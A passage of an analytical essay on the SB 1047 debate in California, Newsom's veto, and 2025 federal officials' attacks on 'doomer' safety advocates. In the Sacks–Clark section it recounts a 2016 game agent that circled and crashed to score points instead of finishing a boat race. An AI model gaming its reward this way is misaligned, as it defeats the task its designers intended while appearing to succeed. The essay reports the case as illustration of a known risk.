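The state senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, before most of the opposition had organized. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22, and several of the changes addressed critics' objections.

The California Chamber of Commerce won one of the first changes to the bill. By then, a developer could exempt a model from the bill's other duties by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that it would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber correctly objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. It concluded that the bill would prevent developers from "training frontier models altogether", but that did not follow, because a developer who could not claim the exemption could still train the model and comply with the safeguards. The committee found the exemption confusing for its own reasons and removed it.

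The threat of prison got much more attention. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter that roughly 140 start-ups signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" on July 1, because perjury requires knowingly lying under oath.

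On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a better version of the argument in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a 14-page letter to Wiener. The firm's chief legal officer pointed out that executives would have to swear to estimates of risks that nobody knows how to measure. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless to the state. The objection is sensible and does not depend on anyone going to jail for an honest mistake. The final bill requires a signed statement of compliance and does not mention perjury.

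The firm was less convincing about start-ups. It wrote that even early-stage AI companies routinely have training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, which they had not necessarily spent on computing for one model. The firm also predicted that the bill would soon cover many start-ups because of Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing. But a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch was exempt regardless of its size, so cheaper computing would exempt more models. The firm was right that the bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the legislature added the $10 million minimum later that month.

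Other August changes replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board with narrower duties. Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove the division and to have the bill punish developers mainly after a catastrophe. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster. That slightly overstates the concession, since the final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat.

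Opponents often described an outdated version of the bill. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accuses Andreessen Horowitz of lying when it said that developers had to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. The bill then required reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean certainty. Several members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that firms would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but the final bill only required firms to consider it. Both claims are close to the February version, in which developers had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and "implement all covered guidance", including the agency's. This makes deliberate lying harder to establish, but it is a poor excuse for the members of Congress, who could have looked up the current text before writing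 to Newsom.

Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, gave a good example of why liability for misuse is hard to design. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, reproduces it from The Orange County Register. A skilled hacker with poor English asks a chatbot to write a professional email in the name of a water-treatment plant's IT director. He uses the email to steal passwords and attacks the plant with his own code. The developer would have had no obvious way of knowing what the email was for. Ball compared blaming the developer to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. He had found a real weakness in the bill's earlier wording, but the final version probably excludes this case because it covers cyberattacks only where the model conducts the attack or gives precise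 instructions for it.

No amendment could satisfy opponents who thought the state should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and AI investor, compared models to electric motors, which have far more good uses than bad. *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capitalists' trade association NVCA, also objects to regulating the technology broadly. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already prohibits bioweapons and large cyberattacks. The argument for regulating uses is strong when the user is a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect. It is weaker for terrorism because, as Astral Codex Ten argued, if al-Qaeda adapted a model for an attack, regulating the user would depend on al-Qaeda complying with California regulations.

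Opponents also raised constitutional objections, which no court ever had to decide. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would burden commerce between states and reach developers with no connection to California. Chamber of Progress thought it would restrain speech, since American courts have treated code as speech.

### Would the bill have ended open-source AI?

Anyone can download an open-source AI model, modify it and run it. Meta's Llama models were the best-known American examples, and start-ups and universities relied on such models because they were cheap. Opponents claimed throughout the campaign that SB 1047 would end open-source models.

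The claim rested mainly on the shutdown clause. The February text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". It left unclear whether "a person" meant anybody or only the developer. If it meant anybody, the developer would have needed a way to switch off copies on strangers' computers. Nobody can do this once a model is public, so releasing a covered model openly would have been illegal. If it meant only the developer, the clause would not have prevented open release.

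Y Combinator warned in a letter that the "kill switch" and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". By June the drafters had added an exception for models released under certain licenses, but the Chamber of Commerce found the exception nearly unreadable. The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition of a shutdown so that a developer had to be able to stop the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy".

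In July, Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, that he had never intended anything else, and that this amendment made the limit "crystal clear".

In its answer of August 2, a16z pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to covered models. On a plain reading, the shutdown duty still applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch as easily as a regulator could. It was right about the wording, but the practical gap was small. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer escaped the duty. Still, a company that risks a penalty of many millions of dollars is entitled to ask for the missing words, and the legislature added them. The final text reads "a covered model controlled by a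 developer".

After that, no clause in the bill supported the kill-switch argument, but the argument had already spread widely. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the godmother of AI, had written in Fortune that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against the bill.

Opponents' second argument about open-source models was better than their first. They objected that a developer remained responsible for dangers that other people might create by modifying its model. That responsibility lasted until somebody else had fine-tuned the model with almost a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest model the bill covered. The Assembly committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across all the fine-tuning below that threshold, writing, "It is not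 clear that this is possible." A model's behavior can change after very little fine-tuning. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and OpenAI's own advice that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning begin to make a difference.

Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly for fear of what strangers might do with them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year of the bill's passage. The most careful version of the argument is in a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a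 gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

The bill's effect on open release would have depended on the model. If a few cheap modifications could turn a model into a weapon, the bill would have kept it from open release, as intended. Otherwise, reasonable care would have been enough, although cautious lawyers might have held back some harmless models too. In August 2024, it was reasonable to say that the bill could deter Meta from releasing its next Llama, but not that it banned open source.

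### Doomers, effective altruists and science fiction

Andreessen Horowitz's letter of August 2 does not use the word "doomer", though the firm's co-founder had used it freely fourteen months earlier. The firm began by calling Wiener's intentions "laudable". It also objected to his "characterization of us as fearmongers", since he had called the claim about jail a "scare tactic". Opponents usually accuse doomers of spreading fear, but here Wiener was accusing the opponents of it.

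Trade groups' formal letters also focused mostly on the bill's text and costs. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) argues that the bill favored the largest existing models and the companies that built on them. Google warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. Much of the informal campaign made cruder versions of the same arguments. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes stopsb1047.com, a website where Andreessen Horowitz told voters that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave them a form letter to send. On its podcast, the firm talked about perjury and about founders who felt "blindsided".

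Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication hostile to SB 1047, reported that critics complained the bill's language was "strategically ambiguous". The phrase is partly an attack on motive, because it implies that somebody made the bill vague on purpose.

Some posts and opinion pieces openly attacked the motives of the bill's supporters. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded on social media to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The post did not mention any clause of the bill or make an argument, so readers had to know already why a link to effective altruism should count against a bill.

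The most developed attack on the motives behind the bill is *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, in the libertarian magazine Reason. "Doomsday-driven" is a related charge, not a use of "doomer". The article reports objections to the bill's text from Li, Ng and Stoica, but its own argument is about where the bill came from.

1. Billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud, backed the AI safety movement with hundreds of millions of dollars.
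2. That movement "has pushed to pause AI research" because it expects sufficiently advanced AI to threaten human extinction.
3. The Center for AI Safety, with money from Open Philanthropy, swayed lawmakers while mainstream experts were busy with their work.
4. The rest of the country has since moved on, but "California radicals" might still decide the nation's future.

This is an indirect form of merging. The article places Wiener and SB 1047 inside a movement that it defines by a campaign for a pause. It never claims that Wiener wanted a pause or that the bill contained one, but leaves readers to make the connection. Some people in the movement had asked for a pause, but neither the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement nor the bill called for one.

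Members of Congress used milder language. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Both were criticizing the bill rather than its author. Ng likewise complained about "hypothetical risks", and Reason quoted Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, as saying that seeing an actual bill like it was almost like science fiction.

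The clearest uses of "doomer" came from people who were not attacking the bill. Goldman, a Fortune reporter, wrote that the debate might look at first like a clash between "doomers" and "accelerationists", but argued that this picture missed serious issues on both sides. After the veto, Alexander wrote that the fight had proved that "AI doomers", by which he meant his own side, were willing to stand up to big technology companies. Goldman also mentioned plenty of snarky memes, and opponents very likely used the word in some of them.

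Attacks on the motives behind the bill had some basis in fact. Alexander wrote that a former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to Wiener before the bill existed. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter in which AI company employees raised the possibility of human extinction. It also quoted the extinction statement and the 2023 call for a six-month pause. A reader could fairly conclude from the analysis that fear of extinction was one reason for SB 1047. But the analysis also notes that the bill would not ban models above a given size.

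### Whose interests?

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, owned a stake in an AI company while the center was lobbying for rules on AI. Critics called this a conflict of interest. The concern was reasonable, since a sponsor's investments matter as much as a venture capitalist's, though Astral Codex Ten considers the charge a smear by trolls. Hendrycks addressed the problem by giving up the equity, which Astral Codex Ten says was worth about $20 million. He also advised Elon Musk's company xAI, which would have had to comply with the bill, and Musk supported the bill.

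The charge of regulatory capture fitted the facts badly. One group quoted on Chamber of Progress' campaign page called the bill a "play for regulatory capture" by big companies with closed models. But Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support. Anthropic did so only after the August amendments. One company might pretend to oppose a law it wanted, but three rivals are unlikely to have done so at once while their trade associations also lobbied against it. Critics could still make the weaker argument that large firms find compliance easier, whether or not they asked for the rules.

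Supporters examined their opponents' interests just as eagerly. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as the champion of "little tech" while owning part of OpenAI, and that it had invested in Li's billion-dollar start-up, which her Fortune article did not mention. He also reported that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and investors and had a daughter on Google's legal team. Readers should know about these ties, but the shutdown clause was not well drafted in August, whatever interests its critics had.

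### How the sponsors answered

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that people did not have to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill. AI could also help hackers or foreign states cripple infrastructure, or help someone build a biological weapon. Wiener and leaders of the other two sponsors told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes than extinction.

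The bill's text largely supports them. Its findings list weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as the dangers, and a loss of $500 million is far less severe than human extinction. The bill also covered harm from a model acting with little human oversight, which reflects the fear of machines out of control, but a legislator could reject that fear and still have reasons to vote yes. More than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, backed the bill, and Ball, who opposed it, noted that some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophic risk from AI.

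Wiener usually responded by describing the bill and avoiding the argument about extinction. He called it "light touch" and said it required only the safety testing that large developers had already promised to do. This was a good reply to anyone who called the bill a ban, but it understated SB 1047, which made that testing mandatory and added audits, penalties and a prohibition on releasing dangerous models. Wiener himself said one reason to legislate was that companies could abandon their promises.

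He also told Goldman that the fight resembled the "Jets vs Sharks", the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". The comparison was unhelpful to him because it made a bill about audits and incident reports sound like one faction's demand.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

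In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to large models even for their most basic uses, regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

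Newsom's second reason is the opponents' argument for regulating uses. His first, that the bill left out small models, is odder, because hardly anyone had campaigned to include them and opponents had spent months demanding the reverse. Alexander thought the constituency for this view was "zero". Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom's message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two reasons are compatible if Newsom wanted rules based on the danger of each use, regardless of the model's size, but he did not explain how such rules would stop somebody from misusing a powerful model in private.

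Newsom sided with Wiener on the points that mattered to people who attacked the sponsors' motives. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He called the bill "well-intentioned" and did not describe it as a ban or mention effective altruism, open-source models or prison. His call for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" came closest to the claims implied by the "doomer" label, and it resembles Ng's complaint about hypothetical risks. In May he had warned against chasing "a shiny object".

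Newsom's veto message may not include all of his reasons. Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely, and Ron Conway, an investor who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021, apparently lobbied him as well. The message doesn't mention any of this, and it wouldn't mention ridicule of doomers either if that had influenced him in private. Public opinion is an unlikely explanation for the veto, since Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% on a poll question that both sides had helped to word, as Astral Codex Ten reports.

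Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help him devise new guardrails, and in 2025 he signed a narrower bill by Wiener. In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had been one of the loudest opponents of SB 1047, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*).

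After losing, some of the bill's supporters thought that perhaps they should join with unions and critics of AI's present harms and ask for much more, since even a narrow bill written by people friendly to technology had provoked so much hostility. Ball urged them not to. He considered most of the AI safety movement pro-technology and proposed passing the audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules separately. Otherwise, he warned, the movement could become "the 'anti-AI' movement it is often accused of being by its opponents".

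## Federal officials take up the word in 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and canceled Biden's AI order, including its requirement that developers report on the largest models. He made David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became senior White House policy adviser on AI. Both men wrote about "doomers" on X that year. Officials made similar complaints in formal speeches and signed documents, but without using the word.

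### Vance in Paris

On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives in Paris that too much regulation could cripple the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as a rebuke to Europe. Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories. The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) does not contain the word "doomer", but "hand-wringing" is a related charge that makes caution sound like a nervous habit. Vance did not aim it at anyone in particular.

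Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the subject of an earlier summit in the same series. He did not discuss extinction. He came closest in a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which made him think of weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison applies to AI misused by terrorists and hostile governments, but not to the fear that AI will escape everyone's control.

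Vance also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a milder version of Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, and the question is worth asking about any company. Vance added that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often" those who already had an advantage in the market. However, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047 in California the year before.

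He closed by saying that none of this meant "that all concerns about safety go out the window", a line that a legislator could have quoted in support of a reporting bill.

### Senator Cruz

According to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a bill. Cruz did not use "doomer" in his opening statement at the committee's May hearing on AI or in his prepared remarks for a September hearing.

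In the May statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz complained that Biden's order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and prepared the way for audits and risk assessments. Some colleagues wanted AI tested for discrimination and wanted officials to publish guidance on good practice. Cruz called such measures "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and said that the country could not let regulation, even "the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation.

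Cruz conceded that the proposals looked moderate but argued that they were dangerous. His argument didn't depend on anyone's belief in extinction, since discrimination is a present harm. The wolf image suggests that somebody was hiding something, though Cruz did not say that his colleagues secretly wanted a ban. He came closer to the usual complaint about doomers in an earlier Congress, when, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, he cautioned against letting "fear of new technology" set off a new round of regulation.

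Cruz reserved talk of catastrophe for the race with China. After the May hearing, he said losing the AI race would be "catastrophic", as reported in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. In September he called the race "existential to the future of the American economy", in remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published as *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. If losing to China is the existential danger, any rule that slows American companies adds to it. People who fear losing control of AI would reply that winning the race won't help if the winner can't control what it has built.

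### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Sacks opened a long post on X in August, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, with "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full. He was referring to the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".

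Sacks gave three pieces of evidence against it. The best models scored similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he said should be impossible once one of them achieves a take-off. And models were becoming specialized, some in coding and others in mathematics, so no single model knew everything.

This evidence shows that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one would happen later. The process that doomers describe starts when AI can do most of the work of improving AI, so one laboratory could still gain a runaway lead after that point even if competition had been close until then. Sacks had a better case against people who expected one laboratory to pull far ahead early, since he could point to five major American companies still competing at the frontier. But he did not name anyone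 who had made that prediction or give a date by which it should have come true, so readers could not check whose forecast had failed.

Many of the dangers that people labeled doomers fear don't require a single winner. Competition, for example, could make companies rush their testing. Sacks also welcomed open models that offered 80 to 90% of the best models' capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. Such models help start-ups, but people worried about homemade biological weapons see them as giving more people access to a dangerous tool.

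He went on to dismiss "apocalyptic predictions of job loss", because people still had to prompt the models and check their output. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, contrasted this with a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs can't settle whether those predictions are right. Mass unemployment is also not a doomer prediction in the strict sense, although Andreessen had stretched the word to cover it in 2023.

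Sacks hedged his argument, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was "no guarantee" the balance among companies would last. He even described the dystopia he thought most likely, in which corporations and the state combine to censor and control people. His post mentioned no bill, legislator or donor. Replacing "doomer" with "someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe" would not change the argument, which makes this the fairest of his uses of the word that year.

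In November, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made almost the opposite complaint, that the predictions could not be tested. If so, the benchmark scores of August 2025 did not refute them. The two criticisms may each be fair to different doomers, but a critic who makes either one has to say which prediction is wrong and who made it.

### Sacks and Clark

In October, Sacks went from disputing the forecast to questioning the motives of the people making it. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Clark recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He called himself a technology optimist because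 he expected AI to advance very far, but he was also "deeply afraid" because companies were growing systems they did not fully understand.

One of his examples was an AI agent that he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but it circled in the middle of the course, crashing and setting itself on fire, because that scored more points than finishing.

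The essay is also relevant to Sacks's August argument. Clark agreed that "self-improving AI" did not exist yet, but he thought AI was already improving parts of its successors and asked where it would be in a year or two.

Clark's proposals were milder than his imagery. He wanted people in AI to listen more to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also wanted the public to force companies to share employment data, monitor and report effects on mental health and children, and publish details about AI systems whose goals had gone wrong. These are reporting rules, and he did not ask for a pause or a ban. But an opponent could be suspicious of his statement that there would surely be a crisis, and that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

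Sacks replied on X the next day, October 14. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Neither remark contains the word "doomer". Pietsch (2025) reported both for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" when they express fear, based on many years of assessing what companies tell journalists. The boat example is better evidence of their sincerity, because they were using it to illustrate the problem years before Anthropic existed or any state had a frontier AI law to capture. Sincere people can still profit from being believed. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, an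 AI safety commentator, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas. The company would have preferred a single federal standard, he said, and had supported California's new transparency law only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said he wanted to avoid a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power.

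Clark also favored thresholds that would protect start-ups. A rule that exempts small companies can't burden them directly, though it might discourage some from growing. It could also favor Anthropic over its large rivals if Anthropic already did most of what the law required. Comparing the law with each company's existing practice could test that, but Sacks did not make that comparison in his post.

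His claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' activity was an exaggeration. Anthropic had some responsibility for the California law, since it was the only major AI company to support it publicly. But the administration soon complained of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, too many to blame on one company.

### Krishnan's advice

Krishnan joined the argument that week with a post about what he called the "doomer" lobby. He advised the safety groups to listen to "people in the real world" who use, buy or sell AI at home and at work, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports. Leicht called the post a "measured articulation of grievances" in *The Devil You Know*, which urges safety advocates and the technology industry's allies on the right to make a deal. Krishnan accused the safety groups of being out of touch, a gentler charge than Sacks's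 claim that Anthropic was frightening people for profit.

Clark had just given his own side similar advice, telling an audience in Berkeley to spend less time persuading people and more time hearing their concerns. People outside the industry don't necessarily share its enthusiasm. When Clark discussed his work at Thanksgiving, a relative of his wife's, a schoolteacher, described a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming.

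Supporters of the safety groups guessed at motives too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, said he thought Sacks was concerned because the movement was growing and people wanted to hold AI companies accountable. He offered no more evidence for this than Sacks had offered for his claim about Clark.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In early November Sacks widened his accusation from one company to a network of donors and organizations, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", an alliance of armed forces and arms makers with too much influence over policy. Roytburg (2025) reported Sacks's argument for Fortune in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

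1. A few wealthy donors linked to effective altruism have given more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI. They include Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.
2. Their money supports much of a network of hundreds of organizations that promote strict regulation or even moratoriums.
3. The network has run a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.
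4. In China, 83% of people think that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States only 39% do.
5. Therefore "propaganda money" has made Americans distrust AI.

Earlier reporting and research had covered the first two steps. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz largely funds, was paying for a fellowship program that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That December it reported on the foundation's grants to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had helped draft Biden's order. Both reports concerned influence over officials in Washington. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, spent years mapping the wider network of think tanks, nonprofits and futurists, and Sacks relied on her research. He added the claim that the network had also manufactured public opinion.

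The $1 billion figure also comes from Weiss-Blatt. It is the total that the donors gave to efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest giver. The total is a poor measure of what anyone spent on persuading Americans, because it covers far more than publicity. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded technical research on controlling AI, including research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The total also includes money from Bankman-Fried, whose fortune collapsed in 2022.

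Donors do fund some persuasion. A Washington Post investigation found that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation were working with influencers to spread the message that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. TWiST Ticker later borrowed Sacks's phrase to title its summary of the investigation *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*.

Sacks's argument is weakest where it moves from the polls to its conclusion. China and the United States differ in press freedom, politics and recent economic history, and any of these could affect how people feel about a new technology. Sacks does not compare American opinion before and after the donors began spending, or look at other rich countries where they spend little, though either would be a useful test.

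Americans' worries about AI also count against him. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people's fears concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If a campaign about godlike machines had formed American opinion, more Americans would presumably worry about them. Krishnan had also said three weeks earlier that the safety groups were out of touch, and groups that out of touch would be unlikely to persuade most of the country.

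Open Philanthropy's statement to Fortune defended its work as thoughtful and nonpartisan, and did not dispute the amounts Weiss-Blatt describes. If those amounts are right, a senator who hears the same warning from ten organizations with one main donor should not count it as ten independent opinions. Organizations that depend on one foundation may also avoid conclusions that would upset it. These are good reasons to check the groups' work and to seek advice from people with other sources of income. Fellows who advise legislators should also disclose who pays them.

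The funding ties are not reasons to think that the warnings are false. As Adelstein put it, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". Weiss-Blatt describes the network as directed from the top, while Adelstein finds it "more fragmented and less sinister". Even if Weiss-Blatt is right, a group's funding doesn't show whether it wants a law that halts AI worldwide or one that requires companies to report accidents.

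A single name for the network makes it easy for writers to lose that distinction. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* counts Palisade Research, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety among the "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists". In the same passage, it attacks the idea that slowing or halting development would lead to wiser decisions. Yet the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, which would have allowed development to continue. Sacks's phrase can blur the groups in the same way, because it can make a legislator who accepts help from one group look like an agent of all of them.

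Opponents of regulation also had a network. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later press report, lists IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch as part of it. In California, the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet each registered nearly $200,000 of lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to a review of state filings quoted in thezvi's *AI #138 Part 2*. Two smaller groups registered a combined $100,000. These sums are far below $1 billion, but they cover only six months of registered lobbying in one state and exclude the companies' own spending. Nobody has compiled comparable figures for the two sides' spending on persuasion.

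Critics also faulted Sacks that December for his remaining AI investments, although his firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI when he began advising the White House. Michigan Public (2025) pointed to his mixed messages about a federal rescue of the industry. He had written that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and, weeks later, that a reversal of the investment boom "would risk recession". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said that any taxpayer guarantee for AI companies would show "what kind of public servants these guys are".

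### From a post to a presidential order

On November 19, five weeks after Sacks's attack on Anthropic, the administration circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that officials, in the draft, blamed recent laws in California and Colorado on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The wording is so close to Sacks's that his post was very probably the source. A White House spokesperson dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation.

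The charge made little sense for Colorado, whose law dealt with discrimination by algorithms and had no obvious connection to companies and donors worried about human extinction.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, found the complaint about capture ironic. The draft relied on the argument that only the federal government may regulate commerce between states, which Andreessen Horowitz had been pressing for months. Hashim said this looked "a lot like the tech industry dictating government policy", Common Dreams reported. The similarity doesn't prove that the industry dictated the draft. But an investor can gain as much by removing a rule as a large company can by writing one, and officials worried about capture should look for both.

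Trump signed the final order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11. It contains neither the word "doomer" nor the accusation about fear and capture. It also omits the earlier criticism of California's law, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that Colorado was the only state the order still named. The remaining objections are about what state laws do, which opponents can check against the laws themselves. Trump complained of 50 different sets of rules, laws that put ideological bias into AI models, and states that regulate beyond their borders.

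The order still contains one attack on motives. In its first paragraph, Trump says that he revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". Biden had required developers to report to the government but left them free to keep building. Trump's accusation comes close to merging regulation with an attempt to stop the industry, though he doesn't call Biden a doomer.

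## Reporting and liability bills and their authors, 2025 to mid-2026

While federal officials complained about state AI laws, legislators in California and New York were writing bills weaker than SB 1047. If SB 1047's requirements had provoked the attacks on its supporters, weaker bills should have drawn milder attacks. They did in California, but in New York a group funded by technology investors and executives spent about $8 million to keep the bill's sponsor out of Congress. The group continued to oppose him after the state had replaced his bill with a version the group supported.

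### The two state laws

After his veto, Newsom commissioned a report from Fei-Fei Li and two other experts. The report favored transparency, on the principle of "trust but verify", and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on it. The bill's final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

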